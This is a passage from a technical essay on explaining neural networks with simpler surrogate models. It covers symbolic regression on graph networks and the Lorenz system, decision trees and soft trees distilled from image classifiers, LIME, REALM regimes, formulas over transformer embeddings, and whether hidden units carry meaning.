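score = ln(error of the next shorter formula / error of this formula) / (number of added symbols)

In one experiment, the formulas with 14, 16, 18 and 20 symbols had errors of 0.0513, 0.0260, 0.0128 and 0.0125. Going from 14 to 16 symbols scores 0.34, from 16 to 18 scores 0.35, and from 18 to 20 scores only 0.01, so the program chooses the formula with 18 symbols.

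That formula came from a graph network, which represents particles as points and their interactions as links. For each pair of particles, a component called the edge model computes a short list of numbers, the message. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and a second component converts the sum into the particle's acceleration. The chosen formula for one number in the message was, apart from constants,

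m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³

where m₂ is the mass of the other particle, Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations, and r is the distance. A physicist will recognise an inverse-square force, because Δx/r³ is 1/r² multiplied by Δx/r, the horizontal part of the direction. The formula mixes Δx and Δy because the network was free to choose its own axes for the message.

This method goes back to *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), in which Cranmer and other researchers recovered known force laws and found a new formula for the density of dark matter haloes that outperformed hand-designed ones. They argue that the method should work because forces on a particle add up, and so do messages, so the conversion from messages to forces must be linear. If the message has as many numbers as the force has dimensions, the conversion can also be reversed, so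 each message is a linear transformation of the true force, which is not guaranteed for longer messages.

Tan and colleagues tested this on four simulated forces acting in two dimensions, and fitted formulas to two numbers from each message. They counted a formula as correct even if it lacked one of the two separations. All eight formulas had the correct form when messages contained two numbers, but only four did when messages contained 100, even though the networks predicted accelerations about as well in both cases. The formulas used the same named variables each time, so names cannot explain the difference. With longer messages, the network could spread a force over many numbers, so no single number had to follow a simple law.

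The researchers also helped the search by supplying Δx, Δy and r instead of the raw positions. Knowing what the variables meant helped them again when they interpreted the results. In two of the systems, the formulas omitted the mass of the particle that receives the force because the edge model had learned accelerations, which do not depend on that mass. This left little for the second component to compute.

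### The Lorenz equations in unfamiliar coordinates

Another experiment with SymTorch removes the meaning of the variables and keeps nearly everything else. The Lorenz system is a standard example of chaos, in which small differences grow until two nearly identical starting points lead to quite different paths. With a dot for the rate of change, its equations are

ż₁ = 10(z₂ − z₁)

ż₂ = z₁(28 − z₃) − z₂

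ż₃ = z₁z₂ − 2.7z₃

The researchers simulated a single path of 160,000 steps and used half of it for training. They hid the three variables by converting each state into ten numbers, each a random weighted sum of z₁, z₂ and z₃. The network had to predict how fast the ten numbers change. Its first layer, a linear encoder, compressed the ten numbers into three coordinates, h₁, h₂ and h₃. A small network with two hidden layers computed their rates of change, and a linear decoder converted these into predicted rates for the ten numbers.

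SymTorch then fitted a formula to each output of the small network. The first was

ḣ₁ = (11.59 − 0.14h₃)(h₃ − h₁) + (0.82h₂ + 4.16)(0.61h₁ + h₂ + 0.50h₃ + 7.09) − 34.48

With the three formulas in place, the mean squared error on the other half of the path was 15.65, about 0.2% of the variance of the quantities to be predicted (about 8,631). The formulas fit well and are short enough to print, but a reader would not recognise the Lorenz system in them.

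Most of the trouble comes from the coordinates. Nothing in the training favours z₁, z₂ and z₃ over any other three independent mixtures of them, because the encoder and decoder can undo whatever mixture the network settles on. If h = Az + c for some matrix A and list of constants c, the same motion obeys

ḣ = A F(A⁻¹(h − c))

where F stands for the right-hand sides of the Lorenz equations. The original equations have seven terms between them. After a general change of this kind, each equation can contain a constant, all three variables and all six of their squares and products, which makes thirty terms. It is the same problem as with the decision tree on turned axes, now in a physical system.

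Some of the mismatch is error, though. The second formula contains the cubic term −0.01h₂h₃², but the Lorenz equations have no terms above quadratic, and a linear change of coordinates cannot introduce any. So no choice of A and c turns the formulas into exactly the Lorenz equations.

To show that the formulas were nearly right, Tan and colleagues converted the formulas' path back into the original coordinates, where it traced the familiar two-lobed shape. The conversion used the random weights they had used to hide the variables. A scientist with only the ten channels would not know those weights.

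The formulas also predicted 200 new paths, from random starting points, much more accurately than the network did. The researchers suggest that the network had fitted its single training path too closely. To be that much more accurate, the formulas must disagree with the network on the new paths, which makes them a better model of the Lorenz system but a worse surrogate for the network.

### Formulas inside a language model

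The researchers also put formulas into Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from 2024. Each of its 28 layers contains a block that takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. This is far too many for symbolic regression, so they compressed the inputs to 32 weighted sums and the outputs to 8, and fitted one formula per output.

Replacing the block in one layer made the model 2.4% faster and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 10.79 to 11.24. Replacing seven blocks made it about 19% faster and raised perplexity to 17.17. Removing those seven blocks would have raised it to about 20, so the formulas reproduce part of what the blocks compute. In Tan and colleagues' own measurements, Llama-3.2-1B matches the perplexity of the hybrid with five replaced blocks and is 14% faster, although they present the hybrids as competitive with other small models.

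The formulas explain very little. Each of their 32 variables is a weighted sum of 1,536 activations, chosen because it varies a lot, not because it corresponds to anything a reader knows. The researchers use the formulas to save time and memory, and do not interpret them.

Named inputs do not guarantee a readable formula either. When the researchers asked Llama-3.2-1B to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, SymTorch's preferred description of its answers was

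x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

The inputs x₀ and x₁ have clear meanings here, but the sine of a three-digit number has no obvious role in multiplication. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra term as a sign of systematic errors, though it could also come from the search fitting a handful of wrong answers. The program's list also included the plain formula x₀x₁, but the scoring rule did not select it.

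### When a network contains a tree

These experiments don't show when extraction is guaranteed to succeed. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) answers this question for decision trees. Suppose a network has d yes/no inputs and computes exactly the same function as some tree with s nodes and at most r tests on any path. Each path down from the top of the tree is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "x₃ is on and x₇ is off". Let AND_S(x) equal 1 when all the conditions in a list S hold and 0 otherwise, and let a(x) be the activations of all the network's hidden units on input x.

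The theorem assumes that every such path is linearly readable from the activations. This means that for each path S there is a list of weights w_S, no larger than some bound τ, with

w_S · a(x) = AND_S(x) for every input x

Under this assumption, an algorithm can, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a tree of the same size that disagrees with the network on at most a share ε of inputs. Its running time is polynomial in d, s, τ, 1/ε, 2ʳ and the number and size of the activations. If all inputs are equally likely, the factor 2ʳ disappears.

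Access to the activations narrows the search. With 100 inputs, there are about 2.5 billion lists of up to five conditions. An algorithm with access only to the network's outputs has no general way to tell which of these lists belong to the tree, and the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Boix-Adserà's algorithm starts with single conditions and keeps those that some weighted sum of the activations reproduces. It then extends each by one more condition and repeats the check. A lemma limits how many lists can be reproduced with small weights, so the number kept stays manageable. The algorithm then assembles the best tree from them.

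Boix-Adserà tried a version of this on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 inputs. For trees of depth five, the largest search checked only about 0.02% of the possible lists, but it recovered four of the five trees perfectly and matched the fifth on 97% of inputs. The trees were artificial, so the test shows that the assumption can hold when a small tree exists, but not how often networks trained on real data contain one. Boix-Adserà notes that many do not.

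The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the result. The activations guide the search, but the finished tree tests x₁ to x_d, the network's own inputs. A doctor can read the tree if these inputs are symptoms, but the theorem also holds when they record whether each pixel is bright or dark, and the tree then tests individual pixels. Boix-Adserà proposes a mathematical ranking in which one class of models counts as at least as interpretable as another if an algorithm can efficiently convert the first into the second. Under this ranking, removing the feature names from a loan tree doesn't make it less interpretable.

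### Why not train the simple model directly?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models with surrogates. She argues that if the inputs are readable, people should train a readable model on the data and use that instead. A surrogate that always agrees with the network makes the network unnecessary, and one that sometimes disagrees misdescribes the network in those cases.

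Vidal and Ferry support the first part of this argument with what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is that quite different models are almost equally accurate on many real tasks. A user can therefore often choose a transparent model with little or no loss of accuracy. The additive students support this for pneumonia and credit risk, where they were as accurate as the networks. They were less accurate than the networks on the other three data sets, although a different kind of readable model might have matched them.

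An auditor can reply that the bank has already chosen to use a network, and the auditor's job is to find out what that network does. Imperfect fidelity is also less of a problem if the auditor uses the surrogate only to find suspicious behaviour and then tests the network itself, as Sarah Tan and her colleagues did with the feature whose effect went in the wrong direction. But an auditor who works this way won't check for anything the surrogate leaves out, such as the interaction between x₁ and x₂.

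Another reply is that a student model can learn better from a network's outputs than from the labels in the data. Two borrowers who both repaid their loans have the same label, but the network may have given one a 55% chance of repaying and the other 99%. These probabilities, known as soft targets, show the student which cases were close. The evidence for this reply is weaker. TREPAN's trees beat trees learned directly from the heart data, but TREPAN used the network's classes, not its probabilities. The additive students learned from the network's scores, but they were compared with other ways of explaining a network, not with additive models trained on the labels.

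A network may also find structure that a direct search would miss. Symbolic regression on the raw particle data failed to recover the forces. If there are a million candidates for the force and a million for the way forces combine, a direct search has to cover a trillion pairs. The graph network allows the two to be searched separately, which reduces the total to two million candidates. Boix-Adserà makes a similar case for trees, and recommends using most of the computation to train a network and then extracting the tree with little further computation.

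Neither of the last two replies is a reason to keep using the network. Once the extracted tree or formula predicts well enough, Rudin would say to deploy it in the network's place, and the network has served only to find it. The auditor's case is different because the network is still making the decisions.

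## What happens when a simple model is fitted to pixels?

In a table of patients, the cholesterol column holds each patient's cholesterol level. Engineers can also store an image as a row of a table, with one column per pixel, but what a pixel shows depends on where the object is in the picture.

The usual test case is MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a model receives 784 brightness values. If the pixels are numbered row by row, pixel 412 is the twentieth pixel in the fifteenth row. Suppose a tree tests whether pixel 412 is bright, and in one image of a 7 that pixel lies on the edge of the long stroke. If the 7 moves one pixel to the right, pixel 412 takes the value that pixel 411 had before, which may belong to the background or to the middle of the stroke. Every other test in the tree also refers to a different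 part of the digit, although a person still sees the same 7.

Much larger shifts are often possible. One training image in *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) can move up to 8 pixels left or 4 right, and 5 up or 3 down, without losing any of the digit. That makes 13 × 9 = 117 positions, and pixel 412 shows a different part of the original image in each.

*On the Preservation of Spatio-temporal Information in Machine Learning Applications* (2020) measured the effect of such shifts on k-means, a program that groups images by comparing them pixel by pixel. Shifts averaging 4 pixels disrupted the groups. At 14 pixels, accuracy fell to 12.47%, little better than guessing among ten digits. A tree's tests depend on pixel positions in the same way, though the experiment did not include trees.

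Most MNIST digits are already centred, as *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) points out, so MNIST is a favourable case for fitting a simple model to pixels. In an ordinary photograph, a dog can be anywhere and any size.

### Trees that test one pixel at a time

Classifying even centred digits takes a large decision tree. In *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms*, Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of tree on the MNIST labels. Their own method, TAO, starts from an existing tree and repeatedly adjusts its tests to reduce errors.

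| Program | What each test uses | Leaves | Greatest depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | One pixel | 805 | 18 | 88.0% |
| C5.0 | One pixel | 942 | 19 | 88.3% |
| TAO | One pixel | 900 | 19 | 88.5% |
| TAO | A weighted sum of pixels | 178 | 8 | 94.7% |

The same three programs needed fewer than ten leaves for a table that describes skin-disease patients by 34 features. But inputs other than pixels can also lead to large trees. The Letter table, which describes capital letters by 16 measurements, needed more than 900 leaves.

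Training a tree to imitate a network hardly helps. In *Rectified Decision Trees*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) trained one-pixel trees on the output probabilities of LeNet-5, a small image network that was right on 99.42% of test digits. These trees had 5,173 nodes and an accuracy of 88.57%, compared with 5,957 nodes and 87.55% for trees trained on the labels. Both sets of trees are larger than those in the table because Li and colleagues did not prune them. The gap in accuracy means that the imitating trees must disagree with the network on more than 10% of digits.

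Li and colleagues suspect that trees cannot learn spatial relationships among raw pixels. For example, in an image with a single row of 28 pixels, exactly two of them bright, a tree can check whether the bright pixels touch by searching from the left for the first one and then testing its neighbour. The tree can express this relationship, but only with separate tests for each position where the first bright pixel might be, 52 tests in total. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same few weights at every position, so a single pair of weights can detect touching pixels anywhere in the row.

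The individual paths don't help a reader much either. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) marked the pixels that a tree had tested to reach its answer, and the pixels were scattered across the whole image rather than grouped in one region.

### Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree

The last row of the table comes from an oblique tree, in which each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. These tests allow a smaller tree but do not solve the problem of position. In a row of four pixels, pairs 1–2 and 3–4 touch, while pairs 1–3 and 2–4 do not. The weighted sums for the two touching pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄, as do those for the two separate pairs, so no threshold can put both touching pairs on one side and both separate pairs on the other.

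In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), Frosst and Hinton made the best-known attempt to turn an image network into a tree, using oblique tests. They had given up on explaining the network through its hidden units, which affect the output only in combination, and wanted a model that reaches the same answers by a sequence of decisions.

Each internal node i of their tree has one weight per pixel, a list w_i that they call a filter, and a bias b_i. The node sends image x to the right with probability

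p_i(x) = σ(β(w_i · x + b_i))

and otherwise to the left. Here σ is the logistic function, and a larger β makes the decision more abrupt. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives P_ℓ(x), the probability that x reaches leaf ℓ. If each of eight decisions is 90% certain, the favoured leaf has a path probability of only 0.9⁸, or 43%.

Each leaf holds one probability per digit, computed from ten adjustable numbers c₀ to c₉:

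Q_ℓ(k) = exp(c_k) / (exp(c₀) + … + exp(c₉))

These probabilities do not depend on the image, which is why Frosst and Hinton jokingly call the model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots". To classify an image, they use only the leaf with the highest path probability. Averaging over all leaves was slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then have to include every filter in the tree. With a single leaf, it includes only the filters on the path to that leaf and the direction taken at each.

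Training adjusts all the filters and leaves at once, in small steps that reduce the loss

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T(k) ln Q_ℓ(k)

where T(k) is the target probability of digit k. (The published formula has another logarithm around the sum, but the sum is never positive, so the version here follows the description in words.) Suppose a tree has two leaves and the image is a 3. The image goes right with probability 0.9 to a leaf that gives "3" a probability of 0.8, and otherwise left to a leaf that gives it 0.1. The loss is −(0.9 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.43, and slightly more than half of it comes from the small chance of going left. Training can reduce it by changing either the filter or the leaves.

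Early in training, some nodes sent almost every image the same way and then stopped improving, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for unbalanced nodes. For each node they computed the average share of arriving images that go right, weighting each image by P_i(x), its probability of reaching the node:

α_i = Σ_x P_i(x) p_i(x) / Σ_x P_i(x)

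penalty_i = −λ(½ ln α_i + ½ ln(1 − α_i))

The penalty is smallest when α_i is one half. An even division makes less sense near the bottom of the tree, where a node may receive images of only two digits, in unequal numbers, so the penalty's strength λ is proportional to 2⁻ᵈ at depth d. Lower nodes also receive fewer images in each training batch, so α_i is averaged over more batches there.

When a tree is trained on labels alone, the target T gives the correct digit a probability of 1. For the distilled tree, Frosst and Hinton set T by combining the labels with the network's output probabilities. They did the same for the Connect4 dataset, which pairs board positions with the eventual result of each game, and for the Letter dataset.

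| Data set | Depth of tree | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

Distillation closed about half the gap between the tree and the network on MNIST, but only a sixth on Letter. Some of the gain on Connect4 and Letter may have been possible without a network. In the comparison by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, an oblique TAO tree trained on labels alone reached 81.1% on Connect4, and ordinary trees, which use one measurement in each test, reached about 86% on Letter.

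Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity, but the accuracies bound it. On MNIST, fidelity lies between 95.97% (if the tree and the network never get the same digit wrong) and 97.55%. On Letter, it cannot exceed 85.1%.

### Reading the filters

Frosst and Hinton claim that each decision in their tree is "at a level of abstraction that the reader can engage with directly", but they did not test this with readers. In the depth-8 tree for MNIST, one path contains 8 filters of 784 weights each, or 6,272 numbers. The whole tree has 255 filters and about 200,000 weights.

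A filter is much easier to read as a 28-by-28 picture than as 784 numbers. The best example comes from a smaller tree of depth 4. When an image reaches the rightmost node on the lowest level, the only likely answers are 3 and 8, and the filter there responds to brightness in the two areas that would close a 3 into an 8. Anyone who can read digits can see why that test makes sense. But this tree has 15 filters, and the accuracies in the table are for the tree with 255.

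The filter is also easy to read because few digits remain for it to separate. A filter at the top of the tree must divide all ten digits into two groups, and no single stroke does that. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) shows the weights of a depth-6 oblique tree for MNIST. The weights near the top form no specific shape and seem to concentrate on a ring-like area, while those further down have more meaningful structure. In a depth-4 tree from *End-to-end Learning of Deterministic Decision Trees* (2017), the recognisable patterns, including the silhouette of a 6, are on the lowest level of tests. Every explanation follows a path from the top of the tree, so it includes the filters that are hardest to interpret.

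Even a clear picture of a filter can mislead. Frosst and Hinton object to explaining a hidden unit by the image that excites it most, because many other images could excite it just as much. The same objection applies to their own filters. The picture of a filter shows the pattern that scores highest for a given total brightness (measured as the sum of squares), but an image passes the test whenever its weighted sum is large enough. A bright smudge in one of the two areas might send a 3 towards the leaf for 8. A node computes the same kind of quantity as a unit in a network's first hidden layer. Li and colleagues accordingly describe soft trees as closer to tree-shaped networks, and consider them much less interpretable than standard trees.

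The filters are also tied to positions. The "3 or 8" filter tests two fixed areas of the image, not the gaps in the 3. If the 3 moves far enough, its own strokes fall in those areas, so the description "checks whether the gaps are closed" is accurate only while the digits stay centred.

One partial remedy is to use fewer pixels per test. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) penalizes the size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero and can remove a whole test if all its weights become zero. A reader then has fewer pixels to consider, but what each remaining pixel represents still changes when the digit moves.

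### Why board squares are easier to read

Connect4 shows that the weighted sums are only part of the problem. In this game, two players drop pieces into an upright board with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The filter at the top of Frosst and Hinton's tree separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. This is the most general decision in the tree, yet one sentence is enough to explain it to a player.

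A square on the board has the same meaning in every game, so players can discuss who holds the bottom centre square. If all the pieces moved one column to the left, the position would be different and might have a different winner. Players can also explain why a square's location matters. Of the 69 possible lines of four, 13 pass through each of the two most central squares, but only 3 pass through each corner. Pixel 412 has no comparable meaning, because a 7 is still a 7 when it moves to different pixels.

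This is still only one filter out of 255. Frosst and Hinton show the first two levels of the Connect4 tree and interpret only the top one, so it is unclear how many of the other filters a player could understand.

### LIME and the switch to patches

LIME avoids the problem by not using pixels as the surrogate's inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes the features a classifier uses from the "interpretable representation" used to explain its answer. For text, the representation records which words are present, even if the classifier uses embeddings. For images, it records which superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels, such as a piece of sky or part of a guitar's neck) are visible.

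To explain the prediction for an image x, LIME proceeds as follows.

1. Divide the image into patches, and describe it by a list x′ with a 1 for each patch.
2. Make many altered copies by greying out random sets of patches. Each copy z has its own list z′, with a 0 for every patch that is grey.
3. Run the classifier f on each copy and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Fit a linear model g to these probabilities, with the patches as inputs, and give more weight to copies that resemble the original.

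In general form, LIME chooses the model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights, and L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L = Σ π_x(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is a distance between the original and the copy, and σ (here a width, not the logistic function) determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. In the experiments, Ω limited the explanation to K patches. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 to explain why Google's Inception network classified a photograph of an acoustic guitar as an electric guitar. The patches that counted towards "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, so the mistake was understandable.

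"Why Should I Trust You?" reports a study with people that is the best evidence that patches work as inputs. The researchers deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The patches in the explanations had no names, but the students could see snow in them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

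Showing and hiding patches cannot explain every classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of one that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The altered copies are also unlike real photographs, and Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues show in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) that the choice of copies affects the explanation. They compared explanations of clean images with those of the same images after adding noise, blur or a change in contrast. The explanations were more alike when they replaced LIME's usual distance with one based on human perception.

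### Why patches do not give a global surrogate

LIME explanations of many images cannot simply be combined into one model of the whole network, because their inputs do not match from image to image. Patch 7 may be snow beside a wolf's paw in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next, and a third photograph may be divided into a different number of patches. Averaging the weights of patch 7 over a thousand images is therefore meaningless, as is a rule like "if patch 7 is visible, answer wolf". The feature map φ changes with every image, but a global surrogate needs one φ for all of them. *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees* (2019) replaces LIME's linear model with a small tree but keeps the patches, so each tree still explains only one image.

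Ribeiro and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to give users an overview of a model. Their method selects a small, varied set of explanations to inspect, using a score for each feature's importance across the whole collection. For text, the score is the square root of the sum of the absolute weights a word receives in different documents. For images, they say the score would have to use something comparable across pictures, such as the colours in a patch, and they leave this to future work. Even with such a score, users would get only a selection of examples and would have to work out the general rule themselves.

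In the wolf study, the students themselves recognised snow in different patches of different images and inferred the rule "snow means wolf". A global surrogate could use that rule if a program could detect snow in any image, but LIME has no such detector.

### Can regimes be readable when the inputs are not?

A compromise between one surrogate for all inputs and one per image is to divide the inputs into a few groups, or regimes, and fit a simple model in each. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) does this using the fact that the hidden units in many modern networks use ReLU, which passes on a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. For all inputs that switch the same units on and off, each of the network's scores is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A deep network has too many on/off patterns to explain one by one, so REALM groups them in three steps.

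1. Distil the deep network into a student with a single wide hidden layer, which has fewer patterns.
2. Record which of the student's hidden units each training example switches on, and group similar patterns into regimes.
3. Fit a linear model in each regime. Fit another linear model, the explanatory gate, to predict which regime an example belongs to.

For images, these linear models take as inputs the responses of small convolutional filters, trained together with the student, rather than pixels. On MNIST, four filters at 24 × 24 positions each give 2,304 inputs, and every input is still tied to a place in the image. On two collections of colour photographs, REALM keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the picture, which leaves 384 inputs. This largely removes the dependence on position, but the inputs still have no names.

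Some of the regimes seem easy to describe. Cheng and colleagues display random training images from several of the ten MNIST regimes and find a formal style of the digit 1 in one, strongly slanted 1s in another and thin upright 1s in a third. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one regime contains close-ups of dogs' heads and another contains dogs seen from the side. The differences are less clear for photographs of flowers.

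These descriptions come from looking at the images, not from the rules that assign images to regimes. One such rule gives input 613 a weight of +0.67 for regime 1 and about −0.7 for regimes 2 and 3. The rule refers to the response of one filter at one location, not to slant. A reader also cannot concentrate on a few important inputs, because the gate uses an average of 2,287 of the 2,304 inputs in the largest MNIST regime. Together, the gate and the ten linear models have about 253,000 weights, more than Frosst and Hinton's tree. Cheng and colleagues report no test of whether people can tell which regime a new image belongs to. If people could, it would show that they had learned the regimes from examples, much as the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's concepts.

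Even then, knowing the regime would explain only part of a prediction. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the linear models with the mix of classes found in each regime, performance fell on all six of their data sets. They take this as evidence that the linear models do most of the predicting. A reader cannot follow these linear models when they are fitted to images.

The same method is easier to follow on tabular data. In data on forest cover, higher elevation favours regime 29 over regime 26. In data on Californian housing, greater house age raises the predicted price in one regime and lowers it in another, which an estate agent could question. But the housing model has 150 regimes, so even a reader who understands every input has a lot to read.

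It is also unclear how well REALM describes the original network. The student learns from a mixture of the network's outputs and the true labels, and the linear models for images are then fitted to the labels alone. Cheng and colleagues report that REALM's predictions on MNIST are nearly as good as the network's, but they don't report how often the two agree.

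## Why can't the network's own hidden units serve as the inputs?

An image network takes pixels as input, but its later layers can produce similar activations for two photographs of dogs that have hardly a pixel in common. These activations therefore seem like natural inputs for the simple model. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Das and Rad, 2020) describes this as a general use of surrogates in deep learning. An analyst records a layer's embeddings for a set of inputs, trains a linear classifier on them, and examines the coefficients for clues to how the network behaves.

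A linear surrogate that takes the last hidden layer's activations as inputs can reach 100% fidelity by learning the network's own weights, because the network computes each class score as a weighted sum of those activations. The surrogate then copies the network's final step but doesn't explain how the pixels became activations. A surrogate built on an earlier layer covers more of the network, but its coefficients still refer to numbered coordinates rather than features a reader can understand.

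### Formulas over embeddings

*From Embeddings to Equations* (Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea further, using three existing transformers (the kind of network behind most current language models) with their weights unchanged. ModernBERT turns a text into 768 numbers, DINOv2 turns an image into 1,024, and SigLIP turns an image and a caption together into 1,152.

Their program evolves a formula for each class's score from embedding coordinates, constants and the four arithmetic operations. It first sorts the coordinates into three to five groups, favouring those that are informative about the labels and do not repeat one another. It then evolves formulas for each group and adds up the groups' results. The researchers ran the search 30 times per task and kept the run with the smallest formulas among those within one standard error of the best validation score.

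| Task | F1 score on test data | Coordinates used | Total size of formulas (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 0.979 | 31 of 768 | 12,642 |
| Which of 20 newsgroups does a post come from? | 0.810 | 113 of 768 | 28,915 |
| Which digit is this (MNIST)? | 0.991 | 17 of 1,024 | 867 |
| What does a small photograph show (CIFAR-10)? | 0.991 | 76 of 1,024 | 45,331 |
| Does a caption match a photograph? | 0.991 | 34 of 1,152 | 46,881 |

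Average scores over the 30 runs were somewhat lower, from 0.776 for newsgroups to 0.982 for digits. Even so, the improvement over pixels is large. Trees that test one pixel at a time needed more than 800 leaves to get 88% of digits right. After algebraic simplification, each of the ten digit formulas has only 13 symbols. The first is

score₁ = d₆₁₈ + d₃₀₃ − d₁₂d₉₀₁ / (d₆₁₈ + d₃₀₃ − 1.73)

where d₆₁₈ is coordinate 618 of the embedding. Anyone with a calculator can work out this score, but nobody can tell from the formula what it is about a handwritten digit that makes d₆₁₈ large. Khorshidi and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas explain decisions in terms of the embedding rather than the raw input. They leave the job of tying coordinates to words or image regions to future work.

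A reader can still learn something from the form of the formulas. All ten printed formulas begin with the term d₆₁₈, which cancels because only the differences between the ten scores affect the prediction. Coordinate 618 therefore affects the prediction only through the denominators, although the researchers rank it as the most important coordinate for digits.

The formulas are short partly because DINOv2, with 300 million parameters, has already done most of the computation. The scores in the table do not measure fidelity, because the researchers fitted the formulas to the true labels and did not compare them with any network's predictions. The printed formulas also contain errors, since some use coordinates that do not exist, such as number 1,043 of a 1,024-number embedding.

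A deeper difficulty may be that a hidden unit's meaning is hard to infer from the formulas for a single task. Coordinates 112 and 687 of ModernBERT's embedding are the two most important in both text tasks. Coordinate 687 is just as prominent in sorting newsgroup posts by topic as it is in the sentiment task, so a reader who saw only the sentiment formulas could be misled into thinking it has to do with approval.

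### Units with several meanings

The simplest code a layer could use would give each concept its own unit. With three units, the activations (1, 0, 0) might stand for "cat" and (0, 1, 0) for "dog". Researchers have long believed that networks mostly use distributed representations instead. *Representational Capacity* (2026) explains that in these representations, each concept involves several units, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

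A hidden unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives this as a main reason for studying directions in the space of activations (weighted combinations of units) rather than single units. Images generated to excite a unit as much as possible also show this mixing. According to *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017), Chris Olah and other researchers found that many such images were "strange mixtures of ideas".

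Whether single coordinates can be expected to have a meaning depends partly on the layer. In some layers, as in the experiment with the Lorenz equations, the network would work equally well with any mixture of the coordinates, because the next layer can undo the mixing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) lists word embeddings and a transformer's main stream of activations as examples. ModernBERT's and DINOv2's embeddings come from that main stream.

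Other layers apply a curve such as ReLU to each unit separately. Rotating the axes before that step would change the result, so the directions of the individual units are special, and training has some incentive to line them up with features of the input. Elhage and colleagues stress that this incentive doesn't guarantee that the units will line up with features.

### Are units better than random directions?

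Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, doubted that units were special even in image classifiers. Earlier researchers had interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most. If φ(x) is the list of activations for image x, and eᵢ is a list with a 1 for unit i and 0 elsewhere, those are the images with the highest values of φ(x)·eᵢ. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the images with the highest values of φ(x)·v, where v is a random direction that mixes all the units.

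They tried this on a network for handwritten digits and on AlexNet. In both networks, the images for a random direction had as much in common with one another as the images for a single unit did. For example, one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left, while one unit picked out digits with either a round stroke at the top or a straight stroke at the bottom. The researchers concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole rather than in the individual units.

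Earlier researchers had judged the images by eye, a handful at a time. But the images that lie furthest along almost any direction may look alike, simply because similar images produce similar activations. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a measurement in *Network Dissection*.

1. Collect images in which people have labeled colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. The collection allowed tests for 1,197 concepts.
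2. For each unit, mark the places in the images where its activation is among its highest 0.5%.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labeled by the area that is either marked or labeled.
4. If the result exceeds 0.04 for some concept, count the unit as a detector of the concept with the highest result.

The researchers tested the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies places such as kitchens and coasts. They applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 activations and repeated the measurement. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If units were no better than random directions at detecting concepts, the number should have stayed about the same.

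Like the 45-degree turn that lengthened the two-test tree, the rotation preserved all the information, but it removed most of the units' meanings.

So units in this layer are much better candidates for a surrogate's inputs than random directions are. But the threshold of 0.04 is low: if the marked and labeled areas each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. The method also keeps only the best label for each unit, so a unit listed as a lamp detector may respond to other things too.

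Bau and colleagues also showed people 15 images for each unit, with the most activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase written by an earlier group described most of the patches. These raters agreed with the phrase for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer and for 57 of the 96 in the first. For the 194 units, a second group accepted 91% of the phrases written by people and 71% of the labels chosen by the program. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the program's labels, because the collection had too few names for simple colours and textures.

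### Three features in two units

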